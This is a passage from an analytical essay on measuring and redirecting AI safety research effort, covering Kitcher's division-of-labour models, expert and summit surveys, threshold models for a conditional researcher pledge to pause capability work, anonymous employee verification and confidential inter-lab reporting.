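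Before any adjustment, the survey's figure of 48 FTEs looks far too high, since the other figures range from 24 to 36. After adjustment, the figures from staff profiles and disclosures roughly agree with the survey, and only the figure from papers is still well below it, by 12 FTEs.

The gap may exist because respondents counted projects that don't meet the definition. The organisers can check this by having the same coders classify both the papers and the respondents' project descriptions. If the coders reject projects that account for a quarter of the reported time, the survey's figure falls to 36 FTEs and the gap closes.

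If the coders accept nearly all the projects, the labs may be publishing less than their employees think. The organisers can then compare labs that publish freely with labs that don't. Suppose the survey and the adjusted paper count both show 20 FTEs at the labs that publish freely, while at the labs that restrict publication the survey shows 28 and the paper count shows 16. Secrecy is then the most likely explanation, because only the labs that restrict publication have a gap. A similar gap at both groups would suggest another cause, such as respondents exaggerating their work or projects taking longer than a year to produce a paper.

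These adjustments could make the check circular, because the organisers would probably have to take several figures in the table, such as the 60% of working time and the fifth of the effort that comes from other teams, from the survey itself. If respondents overstate their time on the task, the survey's 48 FTEs and the 45 from staff profiles will both be too high but will still appear to confirm each other. The organisers can reduce this risk by taking the percentages from time diaries instead. They should also publish the unadjusted figures, so that readers who doubt an adjustment can substitute their own.

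## Using the results to redirect researchers and funding

The checks may leave the organisers confident that about 31% of the invented field does some work on the task. To judge whether that is too little, a funder also needs to know how much solving the problem is worth and how much each extra person would add.

### When a small share is enough

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can either study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Each chemist has a better chance with the photographs, so they all choose them, and they never find the structure because only building models would have worked.

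Kitcher gives each method a return function, which is the method's probability of success if n people use it. One version is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance of success with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly the chance approaches p as people join.

The same function can describe the expected value of work on a problem. Take 100 researchers and two safety problems, where n is the number of people on the problem in question:

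- first problem: 0.6(1 − e^(−n/50))
- second problem: 0.3(1 − e^(−n/20))

The first could eventually be worth twice as much, but the second needs fewer people.

| On the first problem | On the second problem | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 95 | 5 | 0.58 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.67 |
| 68 | 32 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.65 |
| 35 | 65 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 85 | 0.45 |

At the best split, moving one person in either direction gains nothing. If n of the 100 people work on the first problem, an extra person adds about 0.012e^(−n/50) there or about 0.015e^(−(100 − n)/20) on the second. These amounts are equal when n is about 68.

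The second problem should therefore have only a minority of the researchers, and a funder who insisted on an equal split would lower the field's total achievement. But if only five researchers work on the second problem because the rest wrongly think it is covered, the field loses about a sixth of what it could achieve. A newcomer would then add more than six times as much by working on the second problem as by working on the first.

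The total changes little near its peak. Having anywhere from 20 to 45 people on the second problem gives a total of about 0.67 or more, so the survey has to distinguish 5 people from 20, but not 28 from 35.

The right share of researchers to put on a problem can be zero. If two return functions have the same k, Kitcher shows that N people should split up only if ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. If k is 1/50 and the first problem is worth eight times as much as the second, a field of 100 should put nobody on the second, while a field of 200 should put 48 people on it. Kitcher derived the rule for rival methods that can't both succeed, so he could add their probabilities. The rule also applies to separate problems if solving one doesn't change the value of solving the other.

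### Why researchers don't sort themselves out

Kitcher also found that selfish scientists may need little direction. In the example, if the researchers on each problem share its value equally as credit, and each joins whichever problem offers her more, they settle with 63 on one problem and 37 on the other, for a total of 0.68. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends science's practice of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, arguing that this allocates researchers efficiently.

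Both models assume that everyone knows how many people are working on each project. Muldoon and Weisberg dropped that assumption in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011). They scattered 500 simulated scientists over a surface of 35 by 35 units, where scientists who were farther apart communicated less. Each scientist chose between an easier and a harder project of equal value, and could see only the choices of colleagues within a certain radius. When the radius was 12 units or less, most scientists chose the easier project, although the harder one needed more people. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder project.

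These scientists didn't know about many of the people already on the easier project, so they thought it still needed their help. In the worked example, researchers overestimate how many people are on the second problem. A survey could correct either mistake. Muldoon and Weisberg doubted that a scientist could correct it alone, because the colleagues she talks to are a biased sample. Even with a fair sample, she would need to know the size of the whole field to turn a proportion into a number of people.

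A headcount doesn't resolve disagreements about how hard each project is. When the simulated scientists knew who was working on what but held varying beliefs about difficulty, as many as 12% of the 500 ended up on the wrong project. When they also had limited knowledge of their colleagues' work, scientists who could see fewer colleagues divided their labour better under some conditions, because the two errors partly cancelled out. Correcting one mistaken belief could therefore make the allocation worse if another remains.

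Researchers also have to be able to switch problems. *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (Thoma, 2015) uses a different model and finds that dividing labour helps only if scientists are flexible enough in choosing new topics and know enough about work unlike their own. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) adds that moving a scientist from one method to another always takes resources. If 27 people in the worked example moved from the first problem to the second and were half as productive at first, the total would initially be 0.63 instead of 0.69. That is still better than 0.58, but if retraining takes years, it may be cheaper to recruit newcomers.

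### Asking whether an area deserves more or less

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on extinction-level risks, asked attendees whether various areas should get more or fewer resources "on the current margin". Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers, which were on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

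Respondents most clearly supported more work on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. The average was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more. Work on making the long-term future better, beyond ensuring survival, averaged +0.51. Work on takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, which is too close to zero to mean much with so few respondents. Those who expected AI to be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected this later leaned towards less.

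Attendees could also choose up to three fields they thought most needed significantly more resources. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth of 14, with 15% choosing it.

One reader wasn't surprised by the slight lean against work on misaligned AI, given the wording. The reader guessed that some attendees had voted for more of everything, while others had assumed a fixed budget. A respondent's comment supports the first part of this guess. This person thought all the areas deserved much more support, so they answered mainly based on which seemed most neglected. Another respondent wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it. Both answers depend on beliefs about what other people are doing, which the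 survey didn't ask about.

The same reader objected to presenting the results as the views of the field's leaders. The reader said the organisers had invited people partly because they belonged to one cluster of opinion, recommended memos to them in favour of work on AI-enabled takeover, and then polled them. The reader thought this cluster made up maybe 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading any. Another critic listed five groups outside the cluster, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

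### Asking about a specific sum

*Expert Survey* asked a more precise question, though only about technical research. Its organisers divided the subject into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, mainly the authors of important papers in each. The 53 who took part chose the categories they knew about and used a five-point scale to say how far they agreed with two statements about each area:

- Importance: solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage.
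- Tractability: an extra $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The organisers multiplied the two averages to rank the areas. These came top:

| Area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
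| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Very few people determined this order, and one more importance rating of 3 would have moved the top area down to joint fourth. Respondents rated an average of about five areas each, and 29 of the 105 areas got too few ratings to rank. Two of the published top 15 also scored below the survey's minimum of 4 for tractability.

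The summit survey was ambiguous about budgets. Naming a sum of money removes that ambiguity, but the choice of sum matters. For example, access control, which limits who can use or tamper with a system, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and a funder with $200 million to spend might get a different answer.

The survey still left out how much work was already under way. Its organisers concluded that tests for dangerous capabilities were underfunded relative to their importance, but they hadn't measured the funding. Five of the 31 respondents who favoured this kind of work named a lack of funding for talented people as the main bottleneck. That is some evidence of a shortage, but Arb Research's catalogue from the same year shows evaluations were already a large area. Respondents may also have favoured their own specialities, which nobody can check because the answers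 were anonymous.

A tractability rating includes an unstated guess about how many people already work in an area. Someone who believes that 40 people work on the first problem in the worked example and 60 on the second would expect the next researcher to add about seven times as much to the first. The true numbers are 95 and 5, so the next researcher would add more to the second.

"More" and "less" have the same weakness. A researcher who thinks that 40% of the invented field works on the task, and that 35% would be right, will answer "less". The actual share is 31%, so the field has fewer people on the task than she wants. The organisers should therefore ask for a number:

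> "Imagine that the field stays the same size. Out of every 100 people in it, how many should do some work that meets the definition above? Which of the other areas listed should have fewer people as a result?"

Surveyors can then show respondents the current share and ask again. They should also ask about growth, for example how to divide ten additional experienced researchers between the areas, and about what is holding each area back. The broad view in memos at the summit was that AI safety was short of talent rather than money. If so, a large grant to a neglected area might mostly raise salaries.

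The organisers can ask respondents whether they would consider moving to the task, and how many people would already have to be working on it for them to stay in their current work. A funder could use the answers to estimate how many people would switch if they were told the corrected number of people working on the task.

### Whether people act on a corrected figure

People usually accept corrections about what others think or do. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) reviewed 81 papers, mostly in economics, on subjects ranging from immigration to tax evasion. In all but one of the papers that tested a correction, beliefs moved in the intended direction. In about 40% of the studies that could measure how far beliefs moved, they moved at least halfway to the truth.

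Behaviour changed less. The review uses persuasion rates, roughly the percentage of people not yet doing something who start because of the information. These ranged from 0 to 50%, and about a third were above 10%. Most of the high rates came from studies that measured behaviour immediately. For example, the rate was 23% in a study of views on immigrants that measured the effect immediately, but 0.4% in a study of Italian voters that measured it more than a week later. The studies differ in other ways, and very few measured the same people both immediately and later, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to time. Changing research topic takes months and may mean changing jobs, so the lower rates are probably a better guide to how researchers would respond.

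The direction of the response may also differ. Many of the reviewed studies concern behaviour that becomes more acceptable when others do it, such as giving to charity or, in Saudi Arabia, supporting a wife's wish to work outside the home. A coordination survey often has to produce the opposite response, in which people start working on a problem because few others are. Researchers who prefer popular topics won't respond that way.

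The way a correction is presented may also affect how much it changes beliefs. Three of the five largest effects on beliefs came from the few studies that used stories, training or personal experience instead of statistics. Bursztyn and Yang consider this inconclusive, but organisers could easily add a page about the work a particular understaffed team has had to leave undone.

### A funding survey that has run since 2007

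Medical research has a precedent in G-FINDER, a survey of research spending on new products for diseases that mainly affect poor countries. According to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), funders spent $4.17 billion on this research in 2023, nearly $650 million less than at the 2018 peak. Impact Global Health has published figures every year since 2007, so users can tell a bad year from a long decline.

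The report adjusts for changes in survey participation from year to year. Funding fell by $29 million in 2023, or by $70 million after adjusting for a slight increase in the number of organisations taking part. A repeated coordination survey would need the same adjustment. If the share working on the task rose from 25% to 30% in a year, but only from 25% to 26% among people who answered both times, most of the apparent rise would have come from a change in who replied.

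Others use the data to argue for more funding. TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025) compared the $806 million spent on tuberculosis research in 2023 with the $5 billion a year that countries had agreed at the United Nations to aim for. This argument works because there is an agreed target. AI safety has none, so funders can learn from a low figure only that the area is small.

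Measuring a shortage has not been enough to end it. Total funding reached a record in 2018, but DNDi, a non-profit drug developer, pointed out that funding for the group known as neglected tropical diseases was 9.1% lower than in 2009. Drug companies' spending on neglected diseases fell from $824 million in 2018 to $623 million in 2024, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss non-profit drugmakers team up as funding shrinks*. Funding might have fallen further without the G-FINDER survey, but there is no way to test this.

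### How publication could backfire

If 95 researchers are on the first problem in the worked example and five are on the second, 27 should move to the second. If 60 read the results and move, the total is 0.59, barely better than before. If 80 move, it drops to 0.45. Funders can prevent too many people from moving by advertising a fixed number of places, and the organisers can keep a public count of people who have decided to move. More frequent surveys would also help, because a shortage may be over by the time results that take a year to publish come out.

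Some problems need many people to move at once. Kitcher's other return function rises slowly until a critical mass of people has joined. If the second problem worked like this and reached its full value of 0.3 with 30 people, the first person to leave a field of 100 working on the first problem would slightly lower the total. Thirty people moving together would raise it from 0.52 to 0.75. Kitcher's solution is a laboratory director who can move the whole group. Researchers could also pledge to move only if enough others do.

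Respondents may distort their answers once money depends on them. Ottaviani (2019), in *Resource Allocation across Fields*, notes that the European Research Council divides its budget between fields in proportion to applications, which gives researchers in a field a reason to submit more of them. A funder who favoured tasks with few people would create the opposite incentive, and researchers might hide their work to make their area look neglected. If 15 of the 50 respondents working on the task denied it, the unweighted share would fall from 25% to 17.5%. Funders should therefore not use a formula to tie grants to the survey, and they should check its figures against staff records. The organisers can also publish separate averages for how people inside and outside each area rate its importance.

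Funders may also mistake a popular area for a solved one. With 68 people, the first problem in the worked example yields 74% of its possible value. If it needed four times as many people for the same progress, the same 68 people would yield only 29%. *Expert Survey* asked respondents which indicators would best measure progress in each area, and a coordination survey could ask researchers in crowded areas what result would persuade them to stop working on them. Apparent successes may also need checking. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that rewarding only the first discoverer discourages people from repeating each other's studies, so an area can have many researchers but few who test its main findings.

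### Showing the results to half the respondents first

The organisers can test whether the results change anything before they publish them. They choose 100 of the 200 respondents at random, show them the actual share and the field's average guess, and ask the other 100 to wait six months. Then they survey both halves again, with the same questions about predictions and working time. Suppose everyone replies:

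| | Saw the results | Had to wait |
|---|---|---|
| On the task at the start | 25 | 25 |
| Joined within six months | 9 | 4 |
| Left within six months | 2 | 2 |
| On the task after six months | 32 | 27 |

The results appear to have raised the share by 5 percentage points. Without the waiting group for comparison, the organisers would have credited the results with the full 7-point rise. Since 75% of people weren't on the task at the start, the persuasion rate is 5 / 75, or about 7%.

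The margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. Even with all 500 researchers and the same pattern, the margin would be about 5 points. An effect may show up sooner in working time or in applications for jobs and grants, because people can change these without switching topic completely. A change in predictions is easier to detect but less informative, since someone who repeats the figure she saw six months ago may only be remembering it.

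Researchers also talk to each other. If half the waiting group heard the results from colleagues, the share of people who knew them would differ by only 50 percentage points between the two groups, and the same 5-point difference would imply a persuasion rate of about 13%. The organisers should ask the waiting group what they have heard. Assigning whole employers to one group or the other would reduce this sharing, but with only a few labs, one lab's hiring decision could outweigh any effect of the survey results.

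A private message to 100 people can't create the common knowledge that a public announcement would, or show whether too many people would move at once. After the six months, the organisers can publish the results to the whole field, survey both halves a third time, and see whether the people who had to wait now move in similar numbers.

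## Using the results to support agreements between labs

A low figure can attract a researcher to a problem but discourage a company from working on it. If only 5% of the field works on the problem, a researcher who cares about it has more reason to join, because each extra person adds more. A lab that sees the same figure learns that its rivals are spending little, so it may fall behind them if it spends more. Its managers want to know how rivals would respond if it increased its spending first, and a survey of current effort doesn't measure that.

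In September 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but a lab that does so alone risks defeat. Whether a survey could help depends on how much a lab would gain by carrying on while its rival slowed down. Suppose a lab values the possible outcomes like this:

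| | Rival slows down | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Lab carries on | 3 | 2 |

If a lab's managers think there is a probability p that its rival will slow down, slowing down is worth 4p on average, and carrying on is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. The lab should slow down if p is above two thirds, so evidence that raised p from 50% to 80% would change its decision.

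In a true prisoner's dilemma, the 3 would be higher than the 4. If it were 5, the lab would do better by carrying on even if it were certain the rival would slow down, and only a penalty or an enforced rule would make it slow down too. Altman's offer fits the table above, but a company that planned to carry on could have made the same offer. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public within a year, which increased the reward for staying ahead. And p may be low, since Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα* describes deep distrust between Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

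### Ten people waiting for each other

Employees who would like to slow down face a similar problem. The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied such situations in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before she does, which is the point where acting begins to do her more good than harm.

Suppose ten lab researchers are each thinking of refusing to do capability work, meaning work that makes AI systems more capable. The number of others each would need is:

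0, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 9, 9, never

The first researcher refuses on her own. The others see one person refusing, which isn't enough for any of them, so no one else refuses. The two researchers with a threshold of two could refuse together, since each would then see the other and the first researcher refusing. They don't because neither knows the other exists.

Now suppose a survey's organisers publish the ten thresholds without names. The two researchers each see that someone else has the same threshold, and both refuse, which brings the total to three. The two with a threshold of three then join them, followed by the two with a threshold of five, so seven people refuse even though nobody's threshold has changed.

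Publication makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. Each of the two could still wait for the other, especially if she isn't sure the other has read the results. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling's main finding was that such groups may have several stable outcomes, while Granovetter looked at where a group ends up if it starts with nobody acting. The ten researchers have two stable outcomes, one in which one person refuses and another in which seven do.

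The result can depend on a single person. If one of the two researchers with a threshold of two had needed only one other, all seven would have refused without any survey. The median threshold is four in both cases, so the organisers should publish the whole distribution, not just the median. They should also be wary of a low response rate, because one missing answer could change the result.

A survey could ask for thresholds directly:

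> "Suppose other researchers at frontier labs stopped capability work for three months. Out of every 100 of them, how many would have to stop before you did the same? If you would stop whatever the others did, answer 0. If you would never stop, say so."

The survey answers would describe intentions, and far fewer people may act on them, as in Tiede's donation experiments. If people's real thresholds are much higher than the ones they report, the first few to act could end up acting alone.

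### A pledge that takes effect only if enough people sign

In May 2026 a forum post, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposed a survey of this kind followed by a conditional pledge. Each signatory would promise to stop capability work for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab signed. The post suggested seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It left N and K open because the survey was meant to find out whether employees would accept any version of the pledge and, if not, what was stopping them.

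Signatories could keep the promise by taking a holiday or unpaid leave, by walking out against their employer's rules, or by coming to work and refusing to do anything but safety research. The proposal's model was a moratorium on "mirror life" research, which synthetic biologists had pioneered and then voluntarily halted because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

In the ten-person example, a pledge would remove the risk of acting alone only if its organisers chose a suitable N. N includes the signatory, so someone who needs two others will sign if N is at least three.

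| Signatures needed (N) | People willing to sign | Does the pledge take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 7 | 7 | Yes |
| 8 | 7 | No |
| 10 | 9 | No |

Most people worry about too few others signing with them if N is two, and too few people are willing to sign if it is eight or more. Without the survey, the organisers would have to guess what N should be.

Under the proposal, people would sign with their real names, but a secure website would keep the names secret unless the pledge took effect. Until then, the site would show a running count of signatures at each lab, such as 27 at one and 98 at another, without naming the labs. Signatories could see when the pledge was close to taking effect and plan for it. The public could see how many people were willing to make a sacrifice, which, according to the proposal, is stronger evidence of concern than an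 ordinary open letter.

Hiding the labs' names gives limited protection when there are only seven labs. If one tally jumps the day after a dispute at one company, its managers will guess which tally is theirs. Hiding the names also keeps a signatory from knowing whether her own lab is the one falling short, and so whether to recruit colleagues.

The post lists several reasons people might not sign. They could lose their jobs, and some couldn't afford months without pay. A researcher in the United States on an H-1B work visa would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if dismissed. Staff at Chinese labs might face government scrutiny. One reader objected that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve little. The reader also estimated that the labs they trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long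 pause would need staff at xAI to cooperate. The proposal's author replied that labs still needed their researchers, but agreed that the period when a walkout could have a major effect might be ending.

This kind of pressure has at least one precedent. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, employees threatened to leave en masse and got their chief executive back. Brookings' *Researchers united* uses the episode to show how much power AI staff have. But those employees were defending their company's leadership, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered them jobs. People who signed the pledge would defy their managers at every major employer in the industry at once.

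The proposal's author couldn't lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted it. There is no public sign that anyone has run the survey or opened the pledge for signature.

### Proving where someone works without telling the employer

The survey would ask identifiable people about sensitive plans that could get them fired, so the author thought it probably needed approval first from an Institutional Review Board, a committee that oversees the ethics of research on people in the United States. The organisers would therefore need a partner such as a university, and the board would want to know how they would protect the answers.

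They would also have to confirm that each respondent worked at a frontier lab without alerting the lab. The author had no solution, and doubted there was any risk-free way to authenticate a work email address. Randomised response would not help, because it hides a respondent's answers but not the fact that she took part.

Cryptography may solve part of the problem. Mail servers attach a digital signature to most emails they send. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (Londhe, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses this signature to prove selected facts about an email without revealing the rest, which is called a zero-knowledge proof. An employee could prove that an email was sent between two addresses at her company while hiding the names and the text. The software creates the proof on her own computer in as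 little as 3.8 seconds, and anyone can check it in about a fifth of a second.

*StealthNote* (Lisa A., 2025) describes another tool, in which people sign in with a Google work account and the tool publishes their company's domain but not their name or email address. An employer that manages those accounts may be able to see that someone signed in. Copying an old email avoids this, although moving it off a work computer may break company rules. Neither method proves that someone is a researcher, since recruiters and accountants have company addresses too. The organisers would also have to stop people from responding twice.

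These tools suit the survey better than the pledge, because the pledge's organisers need names to publish if it takes effect. Ethereum IPTF's *Resilient civic participation* argues that the safest petition produces only a count, with no list of signers. In Venezuela, 2.4 million people signed a petition for the 2004 referendum on removing Hugo Chávez. A member of the National Assembly published their names and identity numbers on his website, and public employees on the list lost their jobs. A leak from the pledge's website would expose far fewer people, but they would all work for a handful of companies.

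### What a count of signatures can show

In July 2026, two months after the proposal, AI company employees made a much less demanding request in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they promised nothing about their own work. The letter soon had 1,171 signatures, and Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August.

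Signing was also much safer than joining a walkout. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatures from 28 July (24%) are anonymous in a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), also titled *Pacing the Frontier*. About half of the first 450 or so signatories were anonymous on an earlier letter urging Google and OpenAI to refuse certain military uses of their models, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. That letter put pressure on the signatories' own employers, which may be why more of them withheld their names.

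Andrew Trask compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn, in figures quoted by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*:

| Company | Staff | Signed | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4% |

The staff numbers cover everyone, including people who don't do research. The last company's share is probably too high, because the letter lists these signatories only as Google employees, and at least one of them works in Google's cloud business.

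If everyone who signed the letter agreed with it, between 4% and 100% of staff agreed with it. The 96% who didn't sign may have had reasons other than disagreement. Some may never have seen the letter. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that employees circulated it privately before its release, and thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people. Others may have found it too weak or too strong, feared for their careers, or felt that their chief executive had already spoken for them.

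Signatories also had different reasons for signing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because a planned response would be better than a panicked one. The letter's careful wording attracted people who disagreed about whether to slow down, which made it more impressive politically but less informative about what its signatories would do.

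A survey could fill the gap by asking a random sample of the people who didn't sign whether they agree with the letter. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 signed. If 60% of the others say they agree, total support is 100 + 540 = 640 people, or 64%. If 10% say they agree, total support is 19%. The organisers should also ask employees to predict total support, because people who know that only a tenth of their colleagues signed may think that only a tenth agree.

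The letter created public evidence of support for coordination, which a confidential survey can't do. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. After July, everyone in the industry could see that many of their colleagues at rival companies wanted the option of slowing down, though not how many would make sacrifices to get it. If the signatures had been pledges with N set at 50, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would have reached the threshold. But only 18 of the signatures in akrolsmir's copy came from other companies, so xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would have fallen short and the pledge would not have taken effect.

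No 2026 survey of frontier lab staff on these questions appears to have been published, so the rest of the evidence is anecdotal. The Irish Times article, which first appeared in The New York Times, draws on a dozen employees who were willing to talk to a reporter, so it can't show how common their worry is. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, one colleague wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public". Employees outside such a chat may not know that some of their colleagues are worried.

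A union ballot would be better evidence, since it counts votes against as well as votes in favour. Google DeepMind's British employees voted to unionise in May, which Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* calls a first for a frontier AI company. But that vote was about union representation, which people can want for many reasons.

### Pooling figures without revealing plans

Labs could also tell each other how much they spend on the task. They have shown little willingness to do so in public. Only one of the five companies that answered the AI Safety Index questionnaire gave a staff number. Labs may be more willing to give figures in confidence to a third party that publishes only totals.

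The labs would first have to agree on a definition, such as the middle tier used in the invented field, and on a unit. FTEs are a reasonable unit, though labs might also want to count computing power, because a small team with a large share of a lab's chips is a bigger commitment than its headcount suggests.

Suppose five labs in the invented field report 20, 12, 8, 5 and 3 FTEs, and the third party publishes the total of 48. The largest lab can subtract its own 20 and learn that its rivals have 28 in total, but not how many each has. With only two labs, each would learn the other's exact figure. US competition authorities used to offer hospitals a rule of thumb for sharing sensitive data. A third party had to collect the data, the data had to be over three months old, and each published figure had to combine at least five contributors, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. The authorities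 withdrew the guidance in 2023, but it is still a useful test, and the five labs would fail it because the largest supplies 42% of the total. Publishing a range, such as 40 to 60 FTEs, would reveal less.

Totals also have a weakness as a basis for agreements. A lab that will spend more only if every rival does needs to know about the least committed one, and a total can't reveal that. The third party could instead ask each lab in confidence what share of its research time it would like all five to spend on the task:

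| Lab | Spends now | Would like all five to spend |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 10% |
| B | 4% | 8% |
| C | 5% | 12% |
| D | 6% | 10% |
| E | 8% | 15% |

The highest level that doesn't exceed what any lab wants is 8%, so the third party announces 8% and keeps the individual answers secret. If the labs intend to comply, none of them gains by lying. Lab C can't raise the level by asking for more than 12%, and asking for less than 8% would push the level even further below what it wants. Lab B could raise the level by asking for more, but it doesn't want a higher level. However, a lab that intends to cheat has an incentive to name a high figure so that its rivals will spend as much as possible.

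The labs would need audits, because they could cheat, most likely by relabeling existing work. Suppose a lab with 1,000 full-time researchers has 40 FTEs on the task and promises to reach 80. It could reclassify 40 people who work on making its chatbot more polite and claim to have doubled its effort. An auditor bound to secrecy could draw 20 of the claimed projects at random, in proportion to their staff, and have coders check them against the definition. If only 12 qualify, the estimate falls from 80 FTEs to about 48. With so few projects, the true figure could be between about 30 and 65, so the auditor would need a larger sample to tell a modest increase from none. It may be quicker to ask what the 40 newly counted people were doing a year earlier.

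Confidential surveys of the lab's own employees could provide another check. If their answers add up to 45 FTEs but the company reports 80, the auditor can investigate the discrepancy. Some employees already want a role like this, and the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which a former OpenAI employee announced in September, aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments.

Secrets are harder to keep when the published figures change quickly. If the total rises from 48 to 80 in three months, rivals will suspect that someone has found a promising method or a serious problem. Publishing once a year would make such changes harder to interpret, but in a fast-moving industry the figures might be too old to reassure anyone.

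Competition law is another obstacle because it generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. The Irish Times reports that companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause. Publishing last year's combined staff numbers is probably much less risky than agreeing on next year's, and agreeing to delay new models would be riskier still. Even the 8% target might attract a regulator's attention if it took researchers away from products. The labs would face less legal risk if a government ran the scheme or exempted them from competition law, which is one reason to involve governments, as the July letter proposed. Schulman wanted the labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. They could at least agree on definitions and choose an auditor while they waited for legal protection.
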